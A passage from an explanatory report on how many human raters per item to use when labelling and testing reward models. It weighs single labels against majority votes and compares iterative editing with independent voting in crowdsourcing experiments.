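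Choosing where to add labels doesn't always help. Wen and colleagues trained a program to predict which conversation turns would benefit most from another vote. It beat spreading votes evenly at all five budgets on two collections, but not on the third, where it was significantly worse at one budget. Simpler rules, such as choosing the turns with the most uncertain predictions, gave inconsistent results. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that methods designed for unreliable annotators did better than those designed only to find informative examples.

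Extra labour can go into explaining and reviewing judgements instead of adding votes. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for AI agents that operate computers, three annotators judged each recording of an agent's work and wrote their reasons. Experienced researchers then settled the disagreements. The process took about 800 hours, but a reviewer who can read the reasons may notice an error that a fourth annotator would repeat.

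## Testing a model: one rater or more than ten

Developers also use preference labels to test models. A reward model's usual test score is its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Research conflicts on how many labels each comparison needs for testing. One group proved that a single label per comparison is best for finding the better of two models, while another group's simulations favour more than ten. Most of the conflict arises because the two groups measure model quality differently.

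### Why single labels can identify the better model

Dorner and Hardt consider two classifiers, programs that choose between two answers. A reward model is a classifier when it picks the better of two responses. A project with a fixed label budget collects m labels per item, treats the majority label as correct, and chooses the classifier with the higher test accuracy. They prove that, if the budget is large enough, collecting one label per item (m = 1) gives the best chance of choosing the better classifier.

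Items on which both classifiers give the same answer don't affect the comparison. On the others, the classifier that matches the label gets a point, so a wrong label gives the point to the wrong classifier. If the classifiers' true accuracies differ by ε and labels are right with probability q, the better classifier's expected lead is (2q − 1)ε. With q at 0.75, a classifier that is truly five percentage points better is still expected to lead, but by only 2.5 points.

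A majority vote raises the expected lead to (2M_m(q) − 1)ε, where M_m(q) is the accuracy of a majority of m raters. It also leaves the project with m times fewer items, which makes the random error in the lead √m times larger. Single labels are therefore better when:

√m > (2M_m(q) − 1) / (2q − 1)

For three raters and q = 0.75, the majority is correct 84.4% of the time, so the right side is 0.6875 / 0.5, or 1.375, which is less than the left side, √3, or about 1.73. For three raters and any q, the right side simplifies to 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5, so single labels are better however unreliable the raters are.

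Suppose a project has 3,300 labels and wants to compare two reward models, one right 75% of the time and the other 70%. Suppose also that raters are right 75% of the time and that all mistakes are independent.

| Raters per comparison | Comparisons | Expected lead of the better model | Chance that it scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 2.5 points | 99% |
| 3 | 1,100 | 3.4 points | 96% |
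| 5 | 660 | 4.0 points | 95% |
| 11 | 300 | 4.7 points | 90% |

The inequality alone doesn't prove the theorem, because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives only an upper limit on the chance of error. That limit could be looser for one label than for three. Dorner and Hardt complete the proof with Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of error shrinks as a test set grows, so their result requires a large budget. They conjecture that it holds for any budget, and they found no convincing counterexample among nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and test sizes.

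### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem requires raters to be right more than half the time on every item. Since the right answer here is the one most of the rater pool would give, this excludes little except exact ties. Dorner and Hardt also make two assumptions about the items on which the classifiers disagree:

- Labels are at least as accurate where only the better classifier is right as where only the worse one is.
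- Variation in difficulty doesn't do disproportionate harm to majority labels where only the worse classifier is right.

A reward model that shares its raters' biases can violate the assumption about label accuracy. Suppose that on 10% of comparisons, mostly ones in which a long response is worse, only the better of two models is right. The worse model, which favors long responses as the raters do, is the only one right on another 8%. If labels are right 60% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second, the worse model will lead by 2.8 percentage points on average, however many comparisons the project adds. Three raters per comparison would increase its lead to 3.4 points. It would take about 40 to put the better model ahead, so experts who check the facts would be cheaper.

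Dorner and Hardt found that single labels still did better in two thirds of the combinations that broke this assumption. They name two more exceptions that apply even when both assumptions hold.

Using more raters per item helps when a project needs to know how accurate a model is, not just which model is better. If a model and its labels are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the model will score only 62.5%, because a quarter of the answer key is wrong. With labels decided by a majority vote of three raters, it would score 67%, which is closer to its true accuracy of 75%.

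The other exception is when comparisons are expensive to prepare. With q at 0.75, three raters beat one if preparing a comparison costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a single label, because repeating labels then reduces the number of comparisons by less. At 50 cents a label, the threshold is about 62 cents per comparison. Ordinary chatbot responses cost far less than that, but a long recording of an AI agent at work could easily cost more.

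### Simulations that favour more than ten raters

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, asked how to divide a budget of N × K ratings between N items and K ratings per item. Their paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Collecting enough ratings to try every combination would have cost too much, so they used a simulator:

1. For each item, draw the probability of each possible answer from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. For one comment, these might be 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic".
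2. Draw K human ratings with those probabilities.
3. Draw K answers from model A with the same probabilities, so that it imitates the raters perfectly.
4. Draw K answers from model B, whose probabilities contain some random noise.
5. Score both models against the human ratings.

They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination and compared the scores with those from simulations in which the two models were equally good. A test counts as reliable if it finds model A better with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, and K from 1 to 500.

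The five datasets concern the toxicity of social media comments (Toxicity), the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensiveness as judged by people in 21 countries (D3code) and two questions about job-related tweets (JobsQ1 and JobsQ3). Pandita and colleagues used four metrics:

- **Accuracy:** how often the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer.
- **Total variation:** how far the shares of the model's answers are from the shares of the raters' answers.
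- **Wins:** how often one model has a smaller total variation than the other on the same item.
- **KL divergence:** another distance between the two sets of shares, which heavily penalises a model that rarely gives an answer many raters gave.

The table gives the best number of ratings per item at the smallest reliable budget, with that budget in brackets. Model B's answers are 30% noise.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
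|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 (2,500) | 120 (1,000) | 1 (2,500) | 200 (1,000) |
| DICES | 1 (1,000) | 80 (500) | 20 (1,000) | 300 (1,000) |
| D3code | 2 (2,500) | 140 (1,000) | 60 (2,500) | 100 (1,000) |
| JobsQ1 | 1 (250) | 40 (250) | 1 (250) | 1 (250) |
| JobsQ3 | 100 (500) | 240 (250) | 80 (500) | 500 (500) |

When the metric was accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best on four of the five datasets, much as Dorner and Hardt would predict. The paper's main finding, that 1,000 ratings are often enough if each item has more than ten, comes mostly from the results for total variation and KL divergence.

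Each of these numbers is the K with the lowest p-value at that budget, not the minimum needed, and a smaller K may also have passed the test. Some of the test sets are also very small. With 1,000 ratings and 120 per item, the Toxicity test has eight comments, and the JobsQ3 test for total variation has a single tweet. One tweet is enough in the simulator because the distribution fitted to JobsQ3 gives every tweet almost the same split of opinion. About 27% of raters choose the most common answer, and that share typically varies by only 0.4 percentage points from tweet to tweet. A real test with one tweet would reveal very little about a model's performance on others.

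K also sets how many answers each model gives. When K is 120, 120 people rate each comment and each model answers 120 times, so the simulations can't separate the benefit of extra raters from the benefit of extra answers. This design suits a chatbot whose answers vary between attempts. A reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, so for a reward model K matters only as the number of human raters.

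Nobody has yet checked the recommended numbers against newly collected ratings. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) lists this as future work.

A companion study from the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, uses seven datasets of numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale. It finds that five to ten ratings per item are not enough for many common metrics. One is mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean rating of an item and the raters' mean. With 1,000 items, a reliable comparison by this metric needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all.

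That is 25 times the total in *Forest vs Tree*, partly because the models in the companion study were more alike. Neither total applies to every project, since it takes far more ratings to tell two similar models apart than to tell a good one from a bad one.

The companion study also explains why some metrics gain less than others from more ratings per item. Suppose model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12. If new ratings change model A's error to 0.11, its mean absolute error changes, but it still beats model B on that item. More ratings per item therefore improve a count of wins less than more items do.

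### The majority answer or the spread of opinion

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two members of the group, reconciles the advice by tying it to the test's goal. More items help most when the goal is to match the majority answer, while more raters per item help most when it is to match the range of opinion.

For example, 55% of people might call one comment toxic and 95% might say the same of another. A model that always calls both toxic has perfect accuracy against the majority vote, but it overstates the share for the first comment by 45 percentage points. A single rater can't reveal this error because the observed share is either 0% or 100%, and even a model that imitates people perfectly will often seem completely wrong. With 100 raters, the observed share is typically within five points of the true one.

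Accuracy benefits much less from the extra ratings. Once K is large, a slightly noisy model has the same most common answer as a perfect one on nearly every item, so accuracy no longer distinguishes them. Pandita and colleagues illustrate this with 2,500 ratings and the Toxicity distribution. The table shows how often the better model got the better score.

| Ratings per item | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
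|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,500 | 500 | 250 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| By accuracy | 86% | 70% | 65% | 56% | 41% | 23% |
| By total variation | 86% | 78% | 77% | 77% | 82% | 87% |

Part of the fall in the accuracy row comes from counting ties as failures, since two models often have the same accuracy on ten items. Total variation does best with 250 ratings per item, but only by one percentage point over a single rating, and it does worst with between 5 and 25. Korn and Welty say that more than ten raters are often necessary, but in this example a project with one rater per item would do worse by moving to 25.

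Whether a project needs many raters also depends on how it measures the distance between a model and the raters. It can test the model with the same penalty used to train reward models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. If 70% of people prefer response A, a model that predicts 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that predicts 95% has an average penalty of 0.93. These averages are the same whether one person or 20 people label each comparison, so a large test with single labels can identify the model that better predicts how opinion divides.

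This may be why Wen and colleagues, who used the same kind of penalty, got better results by spreading labels over more items, even though they were predicting individual votes. They recommend measuring the value of extra labels on each project instead of assuming it. As with training data, though, testing whether a model handles one controversial question well requires many raters on that question.

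### When the same few people rate everything

The theorem and the simulations treat ratings of different items as independent. In practice, the same person usually rates many items, and their tastes affect all of their ratings.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drew its simulated ratings from real raters and kept track of who rated what. In the Toxicity data, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation reproduced these batches, the total number of ratings needed for a reliable result with accuracy as the metric rose from 500 to 2,500, although one rating per item remained best. With mean absolute error, the total rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of ratings per item rose from 9 to 20.

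The new simulations also changed some earlier results. For accuracy on DICES, the best number of ratings per item rose from 1 in *Forest vs Tree* to 40, even when the simulation did not track raters across items. The best number can therefore depend on how researchers simulate ratings as well as on the metric, so copying a number from either paper would be unwise.

Reusing a very small group of raters can make a test unreliable, however many ratings they give. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the same three people rated emoji summaries from eight AI systems for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings in all. A conventional statistical test, which treats the sentences as a sample but the raters as fixed, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. A statistical test that treated the three people as a sample of possible raters found none. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when one rater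 was left out and last when a different rater was left out.

By the study's calculation, a dependable ranking would need 27 raters, and with three raters even 500,000 sentences would not be enough. More sentences reduce the error from the choice of sentences, but not the error from those three raters' preferences for particular systems. The solution is a larger pool of raters, which doesn't require more raters per sentence. If 27 people shared the work, with three rating each sentence, the number of ratings would stay the same and each person's tastes would matter much less.

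### The best number for estimating an average

Some tests estimate an average, such as the share of people who prefer one chatbot's responses over another's across all prompts. Survey statisticians long ago solved the problem of how many ratings to collect per item in such a test, because they had to decide how many households an interviewer should visit after travelling to a village. The village corresponds to an item and each interview to a rating.

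Let S_b be the variance between items, meaning how much the true average differs from one item to the next, and S_w the variance within items, meaning how much raters of the same item differ. With n items and m ratings on each, the squared error of the overall average is (S_b + S_w/m)/n. If an item costs C to prepare and a rating costs L, the total cost is n(C + mL). The error for a given budget is smallest at:

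m* = √((C/L) × (S_w/S_b))

This formula has the same form as the one for training a reward model when comparisons are costly. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) traces it to a 1977 textbook by Cochran. In these surveys, adding an area typically costs 20 to 25 times as much as adding an interview, and people in the same area are only slightly alike. Under those conditions, the formula gives an optimal sample of about 18 to 20 women per area.

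Rating projects usually have lower cost ratios. Suppose a comparison costs $2 to prepare and 50 cents to rate, a ratio of 4, and the variance within items is 2.25 times the variance between them. The best number of raters per comparison is then √(4 × 2.25) = 3. The next table shows how much more other numbers of raters would cost for the same precision.

| Raters per item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
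| Extra cost | 33% | 4% | 0 | 7% | 40% |

Two, four or five raters are nearly as good as three, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough. If preparing a comparison cost only five cents, the formula would give about 0.5, and the project should use one rater.

Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, warn that the best number may differ between questions in the same survey. In the example above, raters might also judge tone, on which they disagree more. If the variance ratio for tone is 9, the best number of raters for tone is six. The project could use four or five raters for both questions, or ask only some of the raters about helpfulness.

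*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) chose its number of raters by experiment. To measure how accurately written explanations described individual neurons in an AI system, the researchers paid crowdworkers $0.004 per judgment to judge sample inputs. Before the main study, they plotted expected error against cost for different numbers of raters. At most budgets, two raters per input gave the lowest error, or one if the votes were combined with an AI model's predictions. They chose two raters per input and 90 inputs per explanation.

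### Applying this to a reward model's test set

A team that only wants to rank reward models should usually collect labels on as many comparisons as it can afford, with one label per comparison and a large pool of raters. If comparisons are expensive, it should use more raters per comparison. It should also have experts check for biases that the raters may share with one of the models.

If the team also wants to report accuracy, readers need to know how many raters labelled each comparison. When single labels are right 75% of the time, a perfect reward model would score 75% against single labels, 84% against the majority of three raters and 90% against the majority of five. A score of 74% would therefore be nearly perfect if one rater labelled each comparison, but mediocre if five did.

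*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between graphic designs, recommends reporting how well a typical rater does on the same test as the model. Each of its pairs has five raters, and one rater agrees with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A model could score higher than this, although the paper calls it a natural upper bound, because a model that always picked the design most people prefer would match the panel more often than one person with individual tastes does. The 74.1% is also slightly inflated because the rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

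Some teams leave out the comparisons with the least reliable labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on comparisons where the participant had marked one response as much better, because people were more likely to change slight preferences when they judged again. This makes the test labels more reliable, but the score then doesn't measure how a model handles close calls.

Reward models may also do worst on contested comparisons. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that one reward model's correlation with human scores was 0.25 across all 500 items, and less than half that on the items raters disagreed about most. Part of the drop is inevitable, because human scores are harder to predict when raters disagree, but an overall accuracy figure would not show it.

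The number of raters can vary within a test set. With 10,000 labels, a team could collect one label on each of 8,000 comparisons and 20 labels on each of another 100, chosen at random. The random error in a ranking would be only about 11% larger than with 10,000 single labels. The team could use the 100 comparisons to measure how often a single label matches the majority, and then correct the accuracy scores. For instance, if single labels are right 75% of the time, a score of 62.5% corresponds to a true accuracy of (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 75%. This correction assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', which the team can check by seeing whether the model fails mostly on those of the 100 comparisons where raters disagree.

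## Editing and rating compared in the same experiments

A correct sentence that an editor deletes from an article stays missing until someone restores it, whereas if one of three raters chooses the wrong response, the other two can outvote them. Several experiments from around 2010 used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk for both writing and voting on the same texts. These experiments allow a more direct comparison of editing and rating than comparing Wikipedia with a preference dataset.

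### What one more person does

| | Editing an article | Rating a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What the new person sees | Everyone's earlier work | The prompt and two responses |
| What a mistake does | Changes the text until someone repairs it | Adds one wrong vote |
| Who chooses the task | Usually the editor | Usually the project |
| How people divide the work | One can add facts while another reorganises | Everyone makes the same judgment |
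| What quality means | A complete, accurate and readable article | A label that matches the facts or the preferences of the intended users |

Editors see earlier work, so they can build on it, but they can also repeat its mistakes. Raters who judge alone can't mislead one another, although they may share biases.

Wikipedia's editors choose what to work on, so an article tends to attract people who know or care about its subject, and tedious jobs may go undone for years. A rating project has good reason to assign comparisons instead, because if raters could pick their own, people with strong views on a topic might label most of the comparisons about it.

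Editors can also keep improving a short article by adding useful facts, while extra raters can only measure more precisely which of two fixed responses people prefer.

### Steiner's types of group task

The psychologist Ivan Steiner worked out why a larger group helps with some tasks and not with others. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, separated what groups accomplish from what they have the ability to accomplish. Jorgensen (1973), in *Group size*, a dissertation with Steiner on its committee, gives the resulting formula:

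actual productivity = potential productivity − losses due to faulty process

Potential productivity is what a group would achieve if it used its members' abilities perfectly. Groups lose some of this productivity through poor coordination and low motivation. The best group size is the one at which potential productivity exceeds these losses by the most.

How a group's potential changes with its size depends on how the task combines people's contributions. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes the additive, disjunctive and conjunctive task types below, and the University of Oregon's *Task performance* lecture notes include the compensatory type.

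| Type of task | What determines the group's potential | Effect of adding people | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of everyone's work | Potential rises steadily | Pulling a weight |
| Compensatory | The average of everyone's judgments | Errors cancel, with diminishing returns | Estimating a weight |
| Disjunctive | The best member's answer | Potential rises, with diminishing returns | Solving a problem |
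| Conjunctive | The weakest member | Potential falls | Climbing a mountain on one rope |

Averaging raters' scores is a compensatory task. A majority vote works similarly, because votes for opposite responses cancel. The project's organizers decide in advance how to combine the votes, so the raters have almost nothing to coordinate.

Raters can still lose motivation. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report that people put in less effort when nobody can identify their contribution or when it seems to make little difference, and that these losses are typically stronger in larger groups. In a hypothetical project, three raters are each right 80% of the time, and their majority is right 90% of the time. If the project hires five raters instead and they relax because four other people will judge the same comparison, their individual accuracy might drop to 70%. The majority would then be right only 84%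 of the time. The project can easily counter this by recording who gave each label and not telling raters how many others are judging the same comparison.

Joint writing combines several of Steiner's task types. Adding facts to an article is mostly additive, settling on one wording for a disputed sentence is disjunctive, and keeping the article consistent is conjunctive. If each editor has a 98% chance of following an article's date format, the chance that all of them follow it is 82% with ten editors and 36% with fifty. The fifty editors may still have produced a far more complete article, and Kittur, Lee and Kraut looked for this pattern in coverage and readability. Conjunctive tasks cause less harm when one person can take charge of them, as with date formats.

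Steiner's types predict the direction in which potential moves, but they don't locate a peak. For a disjunctive task, if a share p of people can find the answer, a group of n people includes at least one of them with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When half of all people can solve a problem, a group of two has a 75% chance of including someone who can, and a group of five has a 97% chance. The group must also recognise the right answer when a member gives it. Jorgensen tested groups of up to seven people on eight multiple-choice questions, expecting the losses to grow with group size. Scores rose with size, as predicted, but the losses stayed fairly constant. Jorgensen concluded that researchers needed to know more about how size affects losses before they could use the model to predict performance.

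### Writing together and writing apart

Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, paid workers to describe 30 images. They ran two processes on each image:

- **Iterative:** six workers took turns, each starting from the best description so far.
- **Parallel:** six other workers each wrote a description from scratch.

Both processes chose the best description by vote. Each process made five comparisons between a new description and the best one so far, with five voters per comparison. Writers earned 2 cents each and voters 1 cent, so each process spent 12 cents on writing and 25 cents on voting. Ten people then rated every description from 1 to 10.

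The iterative descriptions scored 7.9 on average and the parallel ones 7.4 (p = 0.04). The iterative descriptions were also longer, at 336 characters compared with 241, and once Little and colleagues adjusted for length, the two processes scored almost the same (p = 0.94). The extra length was useful because the task was to describe each image factually, and a longer description can hold more facts. Workers spent about three and a half minutes on average in both processes, but those in the iterative process could spend that time adding to an existing description. A regression that holds an article's length fixed leaves out this additive part of editing.

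In 17% of the changes, workers ignored the earlier text and started again, and in another 13% they mostly cut material. The votes limited the damage because a worse description couldn't replace a better one unless the voters chose it. On Wikipedia, by contrast, most edits appear immediately and other editors undo the bad ones later.

The experiment also leaves out much of what makes Wikipedia hard to coordinate. Little's workers took turns, never editing at the same time or having to argue with each other. Kittur and colleagues use a classification from research on collaborative writing that calls passing a document from one author to the next "relay control", as opposed to the "shared control" of a wiki, where anyone can change anything. An advantage for six people taking turns is therefore weak evidence about an article with 200 editors.

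Little and colleagues also compared the two processes on company names and blurred text:

| Task | Workers per process | Iterative | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 6 | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.4 out of 10 |
| Inventing company names | 6 | 6.4 out of 10 on average | 6.2 out of 10 on average |
| Reading a blurred passage | 16 | 65% of words correct | 62% of words correct |

Each worker in the second task invented five names for a fictional company. Workers in the iterative process could see earlier suggestions, and the average rating had risen to 6.7 by the sixth worker. Yet the parallel process produced the best name for four of the six companies. For an online chat company, the first worker in the iterative process used the word "chat" in all five names, and so did the next two. The corresponding workers in the parallel process used it in only three of their 15 names. A company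 needs just one good name, so variety matters more than a high average. Six companies are too few to settle which process is more likely to produce the best name.

Reading blurred text is the most similar of these tasks to rating, because a computer chose the most common guess for each word. Workers in the iterative process saw the previous worker's guesses, and leaving a guess unchanged in effect added another vote for it. In one passage, the eighth worker's version began "Please do ask anything you need me," while the real text began "Please do not touch anything in this house." Eight more workers changed little, and the final version had 30% of the words right. Several people who worked alone on the same passage read almost all of it correctly.

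This passage shows how sixteen people can contribute far fewer than sixteen independent judgments. It doesn't show that seeing earlier answers is harmful on average, since the difference between 65% and 62% could easily be chance (p = 0.73). A preference project gains little by taking the risk of showing raters earlier votes, because they don't need those votes to compare two responses.

### Buying another edit or another vote

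Dai, Mausam and Weld (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows*, asked when a project should stop editing a text and start collecting votes on it. They designed a program, TurKontrol, to manage an iterative process like Little's. They define a text's quality as the probability that an average diligent worker would fail to improve it. The program cannot measure this probability directly, so it keeps an estimate of how likely each value is for the old and new versions.

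At each step, TurKontrol compares the expected value of three actions:

1. **Submit:** take the version that currently looks better.
2. **Buy a vote:** work out which version it would keep after each possible answer, average the values of those choices by how likely each answer is, and subtract the price of the vote.
3. **Buy an edit:** predict the quality of the text after another worker has tried to improve the better version, and subtract the price of the edit.

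It takes the action with the highest value. The full program looks more than one step ahead, so it can buy a vote that is useful only when combined with a later one.

Unlike an edit, a vote doesn't change the text and can only change which version the program keeps. Suppose the program estimates a 70% chance that the new version is better, the better version is worth $1 more, and voters are right 75% of the time. Keeping the new version without a vote gains an average of 40 cents over keeping the old one. If the program collects one vote and follows it, the average gain is 45 cents, so the vote is worth 5 cents. If the program's estimate were 80%, one vote would be worth nothing, because even a vote for the old version would leave a 57% chance that the new one was better, and the program would still keep the new one.

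The simulations in this paper also show how editing can stop helping even if nobody has to coordinate. For workers with an error parameter of 1, a typical value in the simulations, the formula for the effect of an edit simplifies to:

expected new quality = 0.5 × old quality + 0.25

A text that starts at 0.10 rises to 0.30 after one edit, then to 0.40 and 0.45. If the program accepted every edit, the average would level off at 0.50, where an edit is as likely to damage the text as to improve it. If perfect voters rejected the bad edits, the next edit would raise a text from 0.50 to about 0.56 on average. So in this model, later editors can keep contributing only because of the votes.

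Dai, Mausam and Weld (2011), in *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested TurKontrol with real workers on 40 new images. Each edit cost 5 cents and each vote 1 cent. TurKontrol bought an average of 6.25 edits per image and 2.32 votes per edit, for a total of about 46 cents per image. The baseline was a fixed rule of two votes after each edit, plus a third if the first two differed. For the same money, the descriptions averaged 0.67 in quality with TurKontrol and 0.60 with the fixed rule (p < 0.01).

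TurKontrol bought no votes on the first two rounds of edits, when almost any change was likely to help, and generally bought more as the text improved. At a quality of 0.67, another worker would fail to improve the text about two times in three, so checking the new version matters more. The timing of the votes probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the program also learned which workers were accurate and could stop early when a description was already good.

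The fixed rule needed 8.76 rounds to match TurKontrol's quality. Dai and colleagues report this as spending 28.7% more money, but 8.76 is 40% more than 6.25, and at their prices the extra cost would also be about 40%. They appear to have divided the difference by the larger number, so the advantage of choosing votes carefully is larger than they report.

TurKontrol's model is more optimistic about voters than about editors. It assumes that a voter's accuracy is:

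½ × (1 + (1 − d)^γ)

Here d is the comparison's difficulty, which approaches 1 as the two versions become equally good, and γ is higher for workers who make more errors. The result is never below one half, so extra votes can waste money but can't make the decision worse. This lower limit rules out the mixture of easy and misleading comparisons that can make the accuracy of majority voting peak and then fall as votes are added.

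Dai and colleagues' data suggest that such comparisons exist. Before the main experiment, they collected votes from 45 workers on 20 pairs of descriptions. The majority disagreed with three experts on four of the pairs. Giving accurate workers more weight improved small groups, and five weighted votes did about as well as 11 equal ones. With all 45 voters, though, both methods were correct about 80% of the time, and more voters of the same kind would probably not have changed the result. The experts were computer scientists judging descriptions of images, so the workers may have been right about some of the four disputed pairs.

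### Separating writing from voting

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built Soylent, a word processor that sends text to paid workers for shortening or proofreading. They found that roughly 30% of the work returned on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible, while others made unrequested changes. One worker, when asked to reword a phrase, inserted ten alternative adjectives into the sentence.

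Their solution, Find-Fix-Verify, gives the finding, the writing and the checking to different people. To shorten a paragraph:

1. **Find:** ten workers mark passages that could be shorter. The program keeps those that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix:** five workers each rewrite a passage separately.
3. **Verify:** five new workers flag rewrites with bad grammar or a changed meaning, and the program removes those that a majority flagged.

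Find-Fix-Verify separates finding errors from fixing them because workers who can choose what to fix tend to choose the easiest error, so the same few errors get all the attention. The program instead assigns each writer a passage, much as a preference project assigns comparisons. Writers also can't vote on their own rewrites.

The votes were less reliable than you would expect from the design. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these, along with 15 grammatical ones, so the ungrammatical share fell only from 29% to 20%. Since five voters caught only about half of the ungrammatical rewrites, ten might not have caught many more.

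Voting worked much better in the proofreading tool. Workers found 33 of the 49 errors in five texts and suggested 62 corrections. Although 28 of these were ungrammatical, the ones voters chose fixed 29 of the 33 errors. Proofreading is a disjunctive task, meaning that it needs only one good correction for each error, and voters only have to recognise the best option. The shortening tool offers the user many combinations of rewrites, and one bad rewrite can spoil any combination that includes it. A preference comparison is closer to proofreading, except that both responses may be bad.

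Workers can still have trouble coordinating their edits under Find-Fix-Verify. In a technical paragraph, two workers shortened two parallel phrases, each consisting of a description and a name in brackets. One cut the name and the other cut the description, so the phrases no longer matched. Each cut was reasonable alone, but neither worker could see the other's. Bernstein and colleagues paid an average of $1.41 to shorten a paragraph, of which only 48 cents went to the workers who rewrote it.

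### When rating becomes more like editing

Raters who discuss a comparison before voting no longer judge it independently. If three people each need two minutes to judge a comparison, a five-minute discussion also raises the total work from six minutes to 21, enough for ten single labels. Only one person can speak at a time, and people may defer to whoever has the most authority. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study by Torrance of three-person air force crews solving a problem. Crews failed to adopt the right answer one time in ten when the pilot had it before the discussion, and one time in three when the lower-ranking gunner did.

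Discussion can still make people better judges. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people's own estimates became much more accurate after they interacted with a group. Once they accounted for this improvement, the group's joint answers were no better than a simple average of its members' answers. Two experiments in Stern (2017) suggest that one discussion is enough for a lasting gain. A rating project might therefore get most of the benefit by having raters discuss a practice batch and then label the real comparisons alone.

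These experiments used estimation tasks with correct answers. In a preference comparison, raters who discuss their choices, as OpenAI's researchers did, may agree more afterward because they persuaded each other as well as because they noticed mistakes. Recording votes before and after the discussion would at least preserve the original division of opinion. A project should not count three matching votes after a discussion as three independent judgments.

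Each rater votes alone, but shared guidelines still require coordination because they are an edited document whose rules have to fit together. One author may tell raters to prefer complete answers while another tells them to penalise long ones. If the authors later change a rule, labels made under the old version may no longer mean the same thing. Suppose a project changes its rule on refusals after labelling 6,000 comparisons, 5% of which involve a refusal. It then has 300 labels to check or replace, and everyone in the rater pool has to learn the new rule. This work grows with the number of revisions and the size of the pool, but not with the number of raters per comparison if the pool stays the same.

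A bad rule also causes an error that extra raters will repeat. The evidence on how many people should write the guidelines is only indirect. For example, the Skywork team tested guidelines but did not vary how many people wrote them.

Edited responses are the type of preference data most similar to Wikipedia. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project includes both model responses that people have rated and ones they have edited. An edit provides more information than a rating because it shows what a better answer might look like. A developer can train a model to imitate the edited response, or pair it with the original as a new comparison.

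Assuming that the edited version is always better would be risky. By Dai and colleagues' definition, an average worker who edits a text of quality 0.67 improves it only a third of the time, so labels that automatically prefer the edited version would be wrong for most such texts. Skilled editors working from specific criticism should do better than workers paid 5 cents to improve an image description, but they have less room to improve a response that is already good. Little's iterative descriptions were longer as well as better, so a reward model trained on pairs like these could learn to score longer responses higher.

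Having one editor per response requires little coordination. If a second person edits the first one's version, they have to understand the first editor's aims and avoid undoing the work. If two people edit the original separately, their texts can't be averaged, so someone has to choose between them or combine them. Independent raters can make that choice, with the original included as an option. Following TurKontrol's example, a project could ask for one vote when the original was plainly poor and several when it was already good.
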